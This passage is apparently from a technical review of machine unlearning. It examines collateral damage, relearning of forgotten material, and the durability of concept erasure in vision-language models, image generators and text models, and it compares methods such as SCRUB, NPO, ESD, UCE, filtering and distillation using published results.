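The third assumption is also stronger than the proof requires. LoRA training normally starts with $B$ at zero. Changing $A$ alone then has no effect on any answer, so that change can't carry a penalty or help the model forget. The proof would still work if only the changes that achieve the required forgetting carried the penalty, but that weaker assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is strong and describe their result as conditional.

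The proposition also covers only the region near the original weights where its assumptions hold. Most fine-tuning stays near those weights, but a model retrained from scratch without the target could lie far outside the region, encode nothing about the target and perform just as well on everything else. Even for updates within the region, a small measured loss can't refute the proposition unless someone also measures $K$, $m$ and $e$, because $m$ might be small.

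### Overlap and the strength of the update

The two explanations are compatible, as a simpler model makes clear. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, analysed linear regression, where they could calculate exactly how far an unlearned model's predictions end up from those of a retrained one. Training fits the retained data and applies gradient ascent to the forget set with weight $\rho$. For a single forget example, the prediction for a retained example is off by

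$$\text{gap} = \frac{\rho\, b\, r}{1-\rho a}$$

Here $r$ is the retrained model's error on the forget example, $a$ measures how distinctive the forget example is compared with the retained data, and $b$ measures how strongly a change aimed at the forget example affects the retained example. The formula requires $\rho a$ to be less than 1.

With $a = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, the gap is 0.2 if the overlap $b$ is 0.1 and 0.8 if it is 0.4. Increasing the strength of the update, $\rho$, to 1.5 triples these gaps to 0.6 and 2.4. The damage is proportional to the overlap but grows faster than the strength of the update. With $\rho = 0$ there is no gap, because complete training on the retained data alone produces the retrained model. Developers who have only a small sample of the original data can't do this.

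Zhao and colleagues extended the formula to neural networks by approximation and tested it on small image classifiers. Since $a$ and $b$ don't depend on the unlearning run, developers could estimate them in advance to identify forget sets likely to cause damage.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* provides experimental evidence that overlap increases collateral damage. The researchers trained six small language models (254 million weights) on Wikipedia. For varying portions of the training, they let biology articles update only a small reserved group of weights. The longer this restriction lasted, the further apart the models' internal vectors for biology and other subjects became.

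The researchers then made each model forget biology. Under two of the three methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the most entangled one, at the same level of forgetting. Under the third, they lost about three quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped. The special training may have changed other properties of the models, and nobody has repeated the experiment with pictures. But the data and the algorithms were the same for every model, so the damage depended at least partly on the model.

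### Evidence from real concepts

Chew and colleagues also compared injected and pre-trained knowledge. They taught LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B facts about invented people and landmarks, then used NPO with identical settings to unlearn those facts and facts about real people and landmarks. Scores for the injected facts dropped sharply during the first pass through the data, while scores for the real ones fell much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. These curves measure how quickly a model forgets, not how much else it loses at a given level of forgetting.

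*PULSE* measured that loss in LLaVA-1.5-13B using MMBench, a general test of understanding pictures. The model lost at most about 10 per cent of its original score after unlearning 50 invented people, and more than 90 per cent after unlearning 20 celebrities. The two tests differed in more than the origin of the knowledge, so the gap is weaker support for the proposition than it seems. The paper lists LoRA as the update method only for the invented people, and in the UNLINK-VL experiments full updates did more damage than LoRA.

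Another result in *PULSE* suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. Gradient ascent on invented people lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated both the projector and the language model, but to 48.8 when it updated only the language model. Yet the second version forgot less on picture questions and about the same amount on text questions. Since the model and the facts were the same, updating the projector too would have avoided most of the larger loss.

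GEMMU has the most carefully measured figures for real concepts, because Chew and colleagues tuned each method separately and tested it on new pictures. The table gives percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Model and method | Forgotten, picture | Forgotten, text | Retained, picture | Retained, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original | 74.9 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 80.0 |
| LLaVA, gradient difference | 4.3 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 |
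| LLaVA, SCRUB | 19.2 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, original | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, gradient difference | 13.9 | 31.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 | 87.0 |

Suppressing picture answers need not cause a large loss of retained accuracy, at least in Qwen3-VL. Gradient difference cut retained accuracy on picture questions from 72.3 to 48.5 per cent in LLaVA and from 86.7 to 56.7 per cent in Qwen3-VL. But SCRUB, the method with a frozen teacher, suppressed the picture answers in Qwen3-VL even more thoroughly and lowered retained accuracy by only 2.6 points. On fill-in-the-blank questions with pictures, it lowered accuracy on forgotten concepts from 82.6 to 1.4 per cent and on retained ones only from 76.4 to 76.0.

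SCRUB's result is the best evidence that a model can forget pre-trained knowledge without serious damage, but it applies mainly to picture questions. The model still answered 41 per cent of the text questions about forgotten concepts. Gradient difference suppressed more of the text answers and did more damage. This may be because removing a whole concept does more damage than breaking its link to pictures, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

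The retention scores also mix damage with new learning. In LLaVA, gradient difference raised retained accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions with pictures from 40.4 to 54.6 per cent, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell. The retain set covers the same facts as the retention test, with different pictures and wording, so training on it can teach the model answers it didn't know. SCRUB's small loss therefore applies to concepts that training protected, and concepts missing from the retain set may have been damaged more.

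### How much better tuning could help

Chew and colleagues found that the learning rate can determine which unlearning method looks better. They compared RMU with gradient ascent plus a KL penalty on LLaVA, scoring each by its average performance on retained concepts minus its average performance on forgotten ones. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU scored clearly higher and gradient ascent seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, gradient ascent scored higher by a wide margin. Many untuned settings damaged retained concepts as much as the targets.

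The best learning rate for LLaVA was 0.000001 with gradient ascent and 200 times higher with refusal training, so a shared setting is bound to be wrong for some methods. Even this search may have missed the best results, because on both models five of the eight methods that use training, including gradient difference and SCRUB, did best at the highest learning rate tried. The search also weighted a point of retention the same as a point of forgetting. It could therefore select a setting that forgot a great deal but also greatly reduced retention, so the losses in the table are not necessarily the smallest possible.

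Research on text models suggests that tuning an unlearning method's settings isn't enough on its own. *EvoMU* (2026) describes an automated search for new loss functions and compares them with existing ones, of which SimNPO did best. An extensive search over SimNPO's settings changed its balance between forgetting and retention, but the best version still did much worse than the new loss functions. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) adds that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another, so a developer can't just copy those that worked in a published test.

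Some damage can also be repaired. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a two-stage method. The first stage makes the model forget the target while protecting loosely related examples, and the second uses gradient projection to recover performance on closely related ones. In tests on image categories and language-model safety, the method kept more accuracy than earlier methods. If the second stage reduces the damage without bringing back any of the target, then the first stage did more damage than that level of forgetting required.

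Developers may also cause damage by demanding too much forgetting. Khan and colleagues tested unlearning on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Their reference models, trained without the forget set, still answered 77 to 85 per cent of its questions correctly. At the highest learning rate, most unlearning methods pushed accuracy far below that level, and retained accuracy fell too. Retained accuracy dropped below 70 per cent in 64 of the 234 unlearned models. In Proposition 1, a threshold below a retrained model's score makes $g$ larger than necessary, and the damage rises faster than $g$.

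### Did the model know the facts?

Measuring the damage from unlearning is of little use if the model never learned the facts. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench and found that it had barely learned about the invented people. After the opening "The name of the person in the image is", the typical probability per token of the correct name was about 4 per cent with FIUBench and 10 per cent with MLLMU-Bench. They could trace the answer to particular layers of the original model for real public figures, but they found no clear pattern for FIUBench's people.

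They blame two features of the training data. There are too few questions about each person, and the questions don't name the person, so the model has to learn to recognise a face and recall a fact at the same time. Their own benchmark, ReMem, has 20 invented people with 100 pictures and 100 questions each, and 70 per cent of the questions include the name. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact private details in 91.5 per cent of cases, and in 81.3 per cent when the pictures and wordings were new.

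Poor learning isn't inevitable on the older benchmarks. In *PULSE*, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answered 78 per cent of multiple-choice picture questions about MLLMU-Bench's people before unlearning. Khan and colleagues trained a smaller LLaVA for longer, which taught it to name 62 per cent of the people it would later have to forget. Researchers therefore need to report what their own model had learned before unlearning.

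Kwon and colleagues then trained the model to forget a fifth of the people. When questions included the person's name, the model trained with gradient difference still gave exact answers to 28.6 per cent of those about people it was meant to forget and 74.6 per cent of those about people it was meant to retain. With NPO, the figures were 21.8 and 50.5 per cent. Scores on MMBench fell only from 71.3 to 70.7 with gradient difference and to 68.7 with NPO. So even injected knowledge was hard to remove selectively once the model had learned it well, and the damage was mostly to injected knowledge about other people. All the methods used the same learning rate, however, so better tuning might have reduced the damage.

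Shallow learning could also help explain why injected facts disappear so quickly. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA in the usual way, it scored 18 percentage points higher on the forget set than a model that had never seen those questions. Reordering the answer options reduced this advantage to 5–7 points. The model had mostly memorised particular questions, and a small update may be enough to undo that.

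### Which measure should decide?

Different measures can also rank the same methods in opposite orders. Khan and colleagues compared plain forgetting scores with a distance from the retrained model's accuracy:

$$D = |F - F^*| + |R - R^*|$$

Here $F$ and $R$ are the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets, and $F^*$ and $R^*$ are the retrained model's. For LLaVA on MMBench questions, the retrained model had $F^* = 0.81$ and $R^* = 0.96$. The original model scored 0.99 on the forget set and 0.95 on the retain set, so its distance was 0.19 before any unlearning.

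At the lowest learning rate, ranking six methods by forget-set accuracy, lowest first, gave almost the same order as ranking them by $D$, also lowest first. At the highest rate, the two orders were exactly opposite. Fine-tuning on wrong answers produced the lowest forget-set accuracy at every learning rate, but at the highest rate its $D$ was 1.49, almost eight times that of the model that had forgotten nothing.

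The program that marks the answers can also be too lenient to detect forgetting or damage. When Khan and colleagues removed the answer options from the prompt, a program that accepted the correct letter anywhere in the reply gave the untrained LLaVA 87 per cent. It gave 84 per cent when they replaced the correct letters with wrong ones.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

Existing comparisons change several things at once, so a decisive experiment would vary the shared representations and the update separately. Researchers could train small vision-language models from scratch with different degrees of separation between the target and its neighbours, as *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* did for text. Some models would learn about invented people during their original training, and others would learn about the same invented people through later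 fine-tuning. Before unlearning, both groups should answer questions with new pictures and wordings equally well.

The researchers would then apply gradient difference, SCRUB and a projection method to each model, with the same number of tuning trials for each method. They would measure damage on neighbours left out of both the retain set and the tuning. They would compare the methods at equal levels of forgetting, separately for picture and text questions, and include a model retrained without the target. If the retrained model also did worse on the neighbours, part of the loss would come from the missing data rather than the update.

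The smallest loss that any method achieves at each level of forgetting can help distinguish between two explanations. If crude updates cause the loss, it should approach the retrained model's level as more methods are tried, even in the most entangled models. If shared representations set a minimum, the loss should level off above the retrained model's, and the minimum should be higher in more entangled models. A search can't rule out an untried method that does better, but a similar minimum across very different methods would be good evidence that the loss is unavoidable.

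The experiment could also test the third assumption. If the loss on the neighbours stayed near zero while the target score fell a long way, free directions would exist and the assumption would be false for that model. Comparing the two groups would show whether pre-trained knowledge is harder to remove because of when the model learned it, or only seemed harder because earlier studies compared well-learned facts with poorly learned ones.

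## Does the forgotten material return under further training?

If an update has removed a fact, the model should need as much training to learn it again as a model that never knew it. Researchers test this by training an unlearned model further and measuring how much returns, a process called relearning. The result also matters in practice, because people who download open models often adapt them to new tasks.

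### What a relearning test can show

Fast recovery proves little by itself. Suppose researchers make a model forget Ilse Marrow's occupation and then train it on questions about her with the correct answers. Any working model would soon answer "surveyor", because the new data contain the answer. The informative comparison is with a model that never learned her profile. If the unlearned model needs $N_u$ training examples to reach a chosen accuracy and the comparison model needs $N_n$, the share of training saved is

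$$S = 1 - \frac{N_u}{N_n}$$

If the numbers are 20 and 200, $S$ is 0.9 and much of the knowledge probably survived. If they are 190 and 200, $S$ is 0.05 and there is little sign that it did. A comparison model for invented people requires only another round of fine-tuning, but one for celebrities would require repeating the original training. A rough substitute would be to measure how quickly the model learns to name people it never recognised.

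Slow recovery is also ambiguous, since a damaged model may be slow to learn anything. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes the speed of relearning as a measure of unlearning, and adds noise to gradient ascent to slow relearning down. But when a model relearns the material more slowly than a model that never knew it, the extra delay shows that the model has become harder to train, at least on that material, not that it has forgotten more.

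When forgotten material returns after training on data that doesn't contain it, that is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived. If a model trained further only on pictures of Marrow's neighbours starts to give her occupation again, it can't have learned the occupation from those pictures. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports something similar for a text-only model that had kept only one chosen domain of knowledge. After the model was trained on a small amount of ordinary instruction data, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that the unlearning had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

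### Vision-language models

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* includes a relearning test in its celebrity comparison. After Qwen2.5-VL-3B unlearned three celebrities, the researchers trained it further on 1 to 100 per cent of the forget data, using the original model's answers as the correct ones. In the table, forgetting is the share of answers that don't name the three celebrities, and retention is the share of correct names for the seven others. RAZOR edits selected parts of the vision encoder.

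| Method | Forgetting after unlearning (%) | After 1% of the data | After 10% | After 25% | After 50% | Retention after unlearning (%) | After 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.7 | 13.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 21.3 | 82.0 |
| RAZOR | 94.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 40.3 | 82.7 |
| UNDIAL | 99.7 | 85.3 | 80.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 64.9 |
| HFRU | 99.7 | 84.3 | 92.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
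| MMUnlearner | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 54.7 | 15.7 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| NPO | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

After further training on 1 per cent of the data, SLUG's forgetting score fell by 86 per cent (83 percentage points). On reworded questions it fell by 83 per cent, from 74.7 to 12.3. This was below the score of 22.7 before unlearning, so the model named the three celebrities more often than it originally had.

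The retention columns contain the better evidence of hidden knowledge. After further training on only the three forgotten people, SLUG's accuracy on the other seven rose from 21 to 82 per cent. The model can't have learned those seven names from pictures of other people, so SLUG must have blocked the model's ability to name faces without removing what it knew about the seven. RAZOR and UNDIAL show the same pattern. Knowledge of the three forgotten people probably survived in the same way, though the researchers did not test how quickly the model would learn three strangers for comparison.

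Among the methods that left the model usable, MMUnlearner's forgetting lasted longest. Nearly half of it was lost after training on a quarter of the data, and most after training on half. It was much less durable on yes-or-no questions, where forgetting fell from 59 to 25 per cent after training on 1 per cent of the data. HFRU's fell from 96 to 39 per cent on the same questions. This weakens the claim that changing only the vision encoder removes recognition of the face, although further training may also have made both models more likely to answer yes. NPO's perfect resistance does not count as a success, because that model could hardly name anyone.

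The researchers also trained the unlearned models on 200 to 1,000 pictures unrelated to the celebrities. They conclude that this harms retention and does not bring the targets back. The results for the best methods fit this conclusion. After 1,000 pictures, the models unlearned with HFRU and MMUnlearner still named none of the three celebrities, while retention had fallen from 99 to 46 per cent for HFRU and from 87 to 34 per cent for MMUnlearner.

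UNDIAL is an exception. After further training on 200 unrelated pictures, its forgetting score fell from 99.7 to 72.7 per cent and its retention rose from 2.7 to 97.1 per cent. The forgetting scores of RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent also fell at this point. With 1,000 pictures, UNDIAL's forgetting score returned to 99.7 per cent, but its retention dropped to 25 per cent. A test that used only the largest amount of data would have missed the recovery, because by then the extra training had damaged the model's ability to name people.

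### A more durable result for invented people

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, report much less recovery. They leave the language model fixed and train only the vision encoder and projector, after pruning the neurons most active for the forgotten pictures. A mask also limits which weights can change. If $v_\theta$ is the projector's output for a retained picture and $v_{\theta_0}$ is the original model's output for the same picture, the loss is

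$$J = -\alpha L_f^{\text{picture}} + L_f^{\text{text}} + L_r^{\text{picture}} + L_r^{\text{text}} + \beta\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\theta_0}\rVert^2$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_r$ are ordinary training losses on the forget and retain sets. The forgetting comes from gradient ascent on questions about pictures. The last term, which gives the method its name, helps preserve how the model handles the retained pictures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding this term raised accuracy on retained people from 39.1 to 45.0 per cent and lowered accuracy on forgotten people from 33.2 to 29.8 per cent.

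Wang and colleagues then trained unlearned models on 20 per cent of the forgotten picture data from MLLMU-Bench. Before unlearning, the model had correctly answered 45.8 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about the people in that data.

| Method | Accuracy before relearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) | Share of the lost accuracy that returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge distillation | 29.3 | 30.6 | 8 |
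| MMUnlearner | 29.1 | 37.4 | 50 |
| MANU | 38.6 | 42.9 | 60 |

They take the small rise as evidence that the forgotten knowledge is hard to recover. But without a model that never saw these profiles, the table doesn't show whether the rise comes from old knowledge or new learning. If the test included the questions used for relearning, a model that started at 29.3 per cent and mastered that fifth would gain about 14 points. MMUnlearner's 8.3-point rise could then be entirely new learning. The distilled model's 1.3-point rise would mean that it had barely learned what it was being taught, perhaps because its visual parts had become hard to retrain or because the extra training was too weak.

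The result also applies only to the link between a person's face and the facts about them, which had become hard to restore. Wang and colleagues want the model to keep its text knowledge, and it still answered 43.2 per cent of text questions about the forgotten people correctly. Because the profiles were injected, there may also have been less left to recover than after unlearning a real celebrity, if Chew and colleagues are right about such facts.

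### Erased concepts in image generators

Researchers noticed early that image generators can regain erased concepts when trained further on data that don't contain them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. They ran similar tests with three kinds of object and the character Iron Man. The table shows how often a classifier or another model recognised the erased concept in pictures generated from prompts that asked for it.

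| Method | Celebrities (%), before → after further training | Objects (%), before → after | Iron Man (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0.0 → 36.7 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

A generator can't learn one actor's face from photographs of other people, so the celebrity results are good evidence that ESD and EraseDiff had left the faces in the model. Some models also drew erased objects unprompted, such as one that had unlearned cars but drew a car when asked for an aeroplane.

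Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a linear model. Suppose that erasure has set the weights to zero in every direction that represents the concept. Let $a$ be the clean picture's share of a noisy training picture, $\gamma$ the smallest overlap between any direction in the new training and the forgotten directions, and $\lambda$ the largest variance of the new pictures in the forgotten directions. New training then moves the weights in the forgotten directions by at least

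$$\frac{2\sqrt{1-a}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{a\lambda + 1 - a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, the minimum is 0.28 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.51 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Directions that the new pictures rarely use can therefore move the most. If even one new direction has no overlap, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula gives no minimum. A model that had never learned the concept would also start with zeros there and move in the same way. The proof therefore shows how new training can disturb an erasure, but not how a particular face comes back, which requires some record of the face to have survived elsewhere in the model.

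UCE barely changed under this ordinary training but did worse when researchers deliberately tried to bring a concept back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that objects erased with either ESD or UCE returned in convincing detail after light training. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tested further training on Van Gogh's style itself. The share of pictures without the style fell from 99 per cent to zero for CeFlune and from 92 to 72.5 per cent for AdvUnlearn. For ESD, SPM, UCE and a pruning method, it ended between 1.5 and 18.5 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than the celebrity results, because the training pictures showed the style. The paper adds that easy restoration may be useful, since a requirement to erase something may later change.

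### Leaving stable attention heads alone

*Erased but Recoverable* examines the kind of training that ordinary users do. After erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers used three common customisation methods, including DreamBooth, to teach the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. The table gives the share of ordinary prompts that produced the erased concept before and after DreamBooth training. ResAlign is an earlier method designed to account for later fine-tuning, and SHACE is the paper's own method.

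| Method | Gun (%) | Nudity (%) | Van Gogh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 44 → 50 | 2 → 8 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 28 → 54 | 2 → 2 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 2 → 30 | 2 → 8 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 12 → 14 | 8 → 10 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 4 |

SHACE rests on measurements of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. The researchers customised the original generator many times on harmless subjects and tracked how each head's output changed. First, they found the eight main directions of the output before training, $U_0$, and during training, $U$, and compared them:

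$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\lVert U_0^{\top} U\rVert_F^2}{8}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_0^{\top}U$. If six of the eight directions stay the same and the other two become perpendicular to all eight originals, the similarity is 0.75. The second measure is the change in the output's average size, $|\log(m/m_0)|$, which is 0.69 whether the size doubles or halves. A head ranks as stable if both its directions and its average output size change little in every run.

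When the researchers customised models after erasure, the stable heads' outputs ended up closer to the original generator's than those of other heads. They reasoned that later training tends to preserve and reuse these heads, so an erasure that depends on changing them is fragile. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and erases using the other weights. It uses ESD's training target with the mixed descriptions and picture features from TICoE.

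An experiment on the concept of guns tested whether the choice of heads matters. The last column uses prompts that a program optimised to bring the concept back.

| Heads left unchanged | Ordinary prompts (%), before → after | Optimised prompts (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 |
| 30 most stable | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 |
| 30 at random | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 |

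Leaving some heads unchanged clearly helped, but with ordinary prompts it made no difference which ones. The scores move in steps of 2 points, so the gaps between the last three rows may be only one or two prompts. With optimised prompts, the stable heads gave much better results, but most of that advantage existed before the further training. Scores then rose by 6 points for stable heads, 8 for random ones and 10 for the least stable. The durability may therefore come more from limiting where the erasure can act than from the stability of the heads.

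The dog used in the main test was also a weak check on generalisation, since dogs were among the subjects used to find the stable heads. But SHACE did equally well with a person and a vase, at 4 per cent each, and with two kinds of fine-tuning not used to choose the heads. Training three times as long raised the gun score only from 6 to 8 per cent. The paper acknowledges that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on the concept itself.

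### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an erasure might work. The model may steer away from a concept it can still draw, or it may become much less likely to produce the concept under any guidance. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three painting styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in images generated from ordinary prompts and from inputs optimised to recover it, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts.

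| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts (%) | Erased concept, optimised inputs (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD, all layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful. With optimised inputs, models treated with UCE or the lighter version of ESD still produced the concept most of the time, so these methods had mainly taught the model to avoid it. Gradient ascent, the task vector and STEREO came closer to removing the concept but did more damage to unrelated ones. The methods do not fall neatly into two groups, though. When the erased model had to finish a picture that the original model had begun, STEREO's recognition score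 rose to 21 per cent, while gradient ascent's stayed at 3 per cent. A generator without the concept might also complete such a picture if enough of it were already there, so this test also needs a comparison model.

Avoided concepts do not always return most easily under further training. UCE was the easiest method to overcome with optimised inputs, but the most stable when Suriyakumar and colleagues trained it on other celebrities. Its edit apparently leaves the concept in the model but blocks the path from the name in a way that ordinary training seldom disturbs. Resistance to either optimised inputs or further training is therefore poor evidence of resistance to the other.

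### Filtering the data before training

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer can try to filter it out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presented this filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open text models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) described filtering as "substantially more durable" than unlearning afterwards, and tested whether active suppression during training could improve on it.

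They trained text-only models with up to about 1 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 per cent of the training text. Their own method, DETER, adds one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. To measure durability, they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

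| Method, largest model | Medical tokens needed (millions) | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Filtering with suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The filtered model is close to the baseline that relearning tests need, because it had seen little medical text. It caught up after 100,000 tokens, about 0.0005 per cent of the roughly 20 billion in its original training. Fast relearning therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model retained the material, since a model with little exposure to a subject can also reach some benchmarks quickly. DETER needed 2 million tokens, which is 20 times as many but still only about 0.01 per cent of the original training. Since the filtered model already knew little about medicine, the extra delay must come from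 DETER making medicine harder to learn.

The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times the filtering figure in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, and general text prediction hardly suffered. Performance on biology, the neighbouring subject, fell slightly more than under filtering alone. On medical questions, DETER's lead over word-level filtering disappeared by the end of a longer test. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already missed most of the medical text, so the RMU result doesn't show how well RMU hides knowledge a model has acquired.

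Filtering also deprives image generators of useful training data, because they can learn about light, shadow and composition from a picture of a gun. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to preserve this general knowledge by training a separate branch of the network on restricted concepts and detaching it before use. They treated 131 kinds of dog and related animals as allowed and 869 other classes as restricted.

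| Training | Restricted classes still drawn (%) | Allowed classes drawn correctly (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 67 | 82 | 7.9 |
| Allowed data only | 2 | 80 | 10.7 |
| Detachable branch, removed | 0 | 81 | 8.4 |

The detachable branch recovered most of the quality that filtering lost. However, these figures measure suppression. The remaining branch also learned from pictures of the restricted classes, so it might relearn them faster than a model trained only on allowed data.

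### Distilling into a new network

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies it after ordinary unlearning. The student starts from random weights and learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that remains in that model's weights but no longer appears in its outputs. Visual knowledge distillation instead keeps the existing model's weights and only holds some of its outputs steady.

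The experiments used text models that had to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. Models that had only undergone unlearning relearned the material quickly, whether the method was gradient difference, RMU or one that pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty. Students distilled from these models still behaved as if they had forgotten the material, and they relearned it substantially more slowly. The paper compares both with full retraining, which is the right standard for judging whether anything survived. Distillation can only be as good as the unlearning before it, because a fact that still appears in the unlearned model's outputs can pass to the student.

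The routes differ greatly in cost and in when a developer must choose them.

| Route | Training required | Use for a later deletion request | Evidence on durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A short extra run | Practical | Mixed, in vision-language models and image generators |
| Filtering | Full training from scratch | Requires retraining | Text-only models |
| Filtering with suppression | Full training, with about 2 per cent more steps | Requires retraining | Text-only models of up to about 1 billion weights |
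| Detachable branch | Full training with a new design | Only for concepts chosen in advance | Suppression in image generators |
| Distillation | A new network trained on the unlearned model's outputs | Possible, but expensive each time | Text-only models |

Filtering suits cases where a developer can name the category in advance, such as weapons, and spread the expense over all later users. It can't help Ilse Marrow if her request arrives after the model is finished. Distillation could help her, but the developer would have to train a new network for her or make her wait until enough requests had accumulated. Sundara Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own design has the same limit and that unlearning remains necessary for concepts identified only after training.
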